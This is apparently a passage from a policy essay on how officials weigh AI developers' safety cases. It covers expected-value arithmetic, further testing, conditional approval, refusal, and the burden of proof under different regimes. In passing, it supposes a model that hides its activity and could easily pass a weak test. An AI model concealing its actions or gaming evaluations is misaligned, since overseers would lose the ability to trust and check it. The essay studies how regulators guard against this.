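Suppose a company wants to let a new model run research projects on its own, and its safety case depends on the claim that the model cannot hide what it is doing. The official is 95% confident in that claim. Approval would bring $3 billion in benefits, but if the claim is false, it would also cause an average of $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is therefore $5 billion, so accepting the case now would lose $2 billion on average, while refusing it would bring neither the benefits nor the harm.

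Now suppose a further test would catch a false claim 80% of the time and would never reject a true one, but the delay would cost $1 billion. The chance that the claim is false and the test misses it is 1%. The model would pass 96% of the time, so the expected benefits are $2.88 billion and the expected harm is $1 billion. Asking for the test is the best choice, with an expected gain of $0.88 billion after the cost of the delay.

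If the test would catch a false claim only 10% of the time, the official would still lose money on average by approving a model that passed it. The test would be a waste of time, and the official should refuse or ask for different evidence. A test that a deceptive model could easily pass is likely to have this problem. Before asking for evidence, an official should therefore decide which result would change the decision. If the official asks only for "more testing", the company can't know when it has done enough.

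**Acceptance** makes most sense when the possible harm is limited or reversible. The FAA does not ask for calculations on minor failures because it considers common industry practice sufficient. An official could likewise accept a well-argued case for a coding assistant without asking for a failure rate. Asking for one where little is at stake would take staff and time away from more dangerous systems.

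**Conditions** allow an official to approve the part of a case that the evidence supports. The official might permit a model to work only inside the company, limit the number of copies, or require a new safety case after six months. HSE similarly accepted temporary measures, as long as the timetable for permanent repairs reflected the size of the risk. However, someone has to enforce the conditions. Approval also becomes harder to withdraw once thousands of staff or customers rely on a model, so the official should announce in advance what would lead to withdrawal.

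**Refusal** is the right choice if the risk would be unacceptable even after every practical safeguard, or if no available evidence could establish a claim that the safety case depends on. Refusing deprives the public of any benefits the model would have brought, and a less careful developer might release something similar. But a company can make the argument about rivals for almost any model, so the official should ask for evidence that a particular rival is close to releasing one like it. A refusal is more useful to the company if it identifies the claim that failed and the evidence that could support it.

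The burden of proof matters most when the official is unsure. An oil platform or aircraft can't operate until the company has convinced the regulator. Under the EU's code, a company decides for itself whether its risks are acceptable, but has to justify the decision to the AI Office. In California, a developer can release a model without convincing anyone, and the state has to prove afterwards that the developer broke the law.

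The same evidence can therefore lead to opposite results. If a reviewer concludes that a model is probably safe but that the company has not shown it, a regulator with the powers of an offshore safety regulator could refuse permission. But California's attorney general would have no grounds to act under SB 53 unless the company had also made a misleading statement or broken one of the law's other rules.
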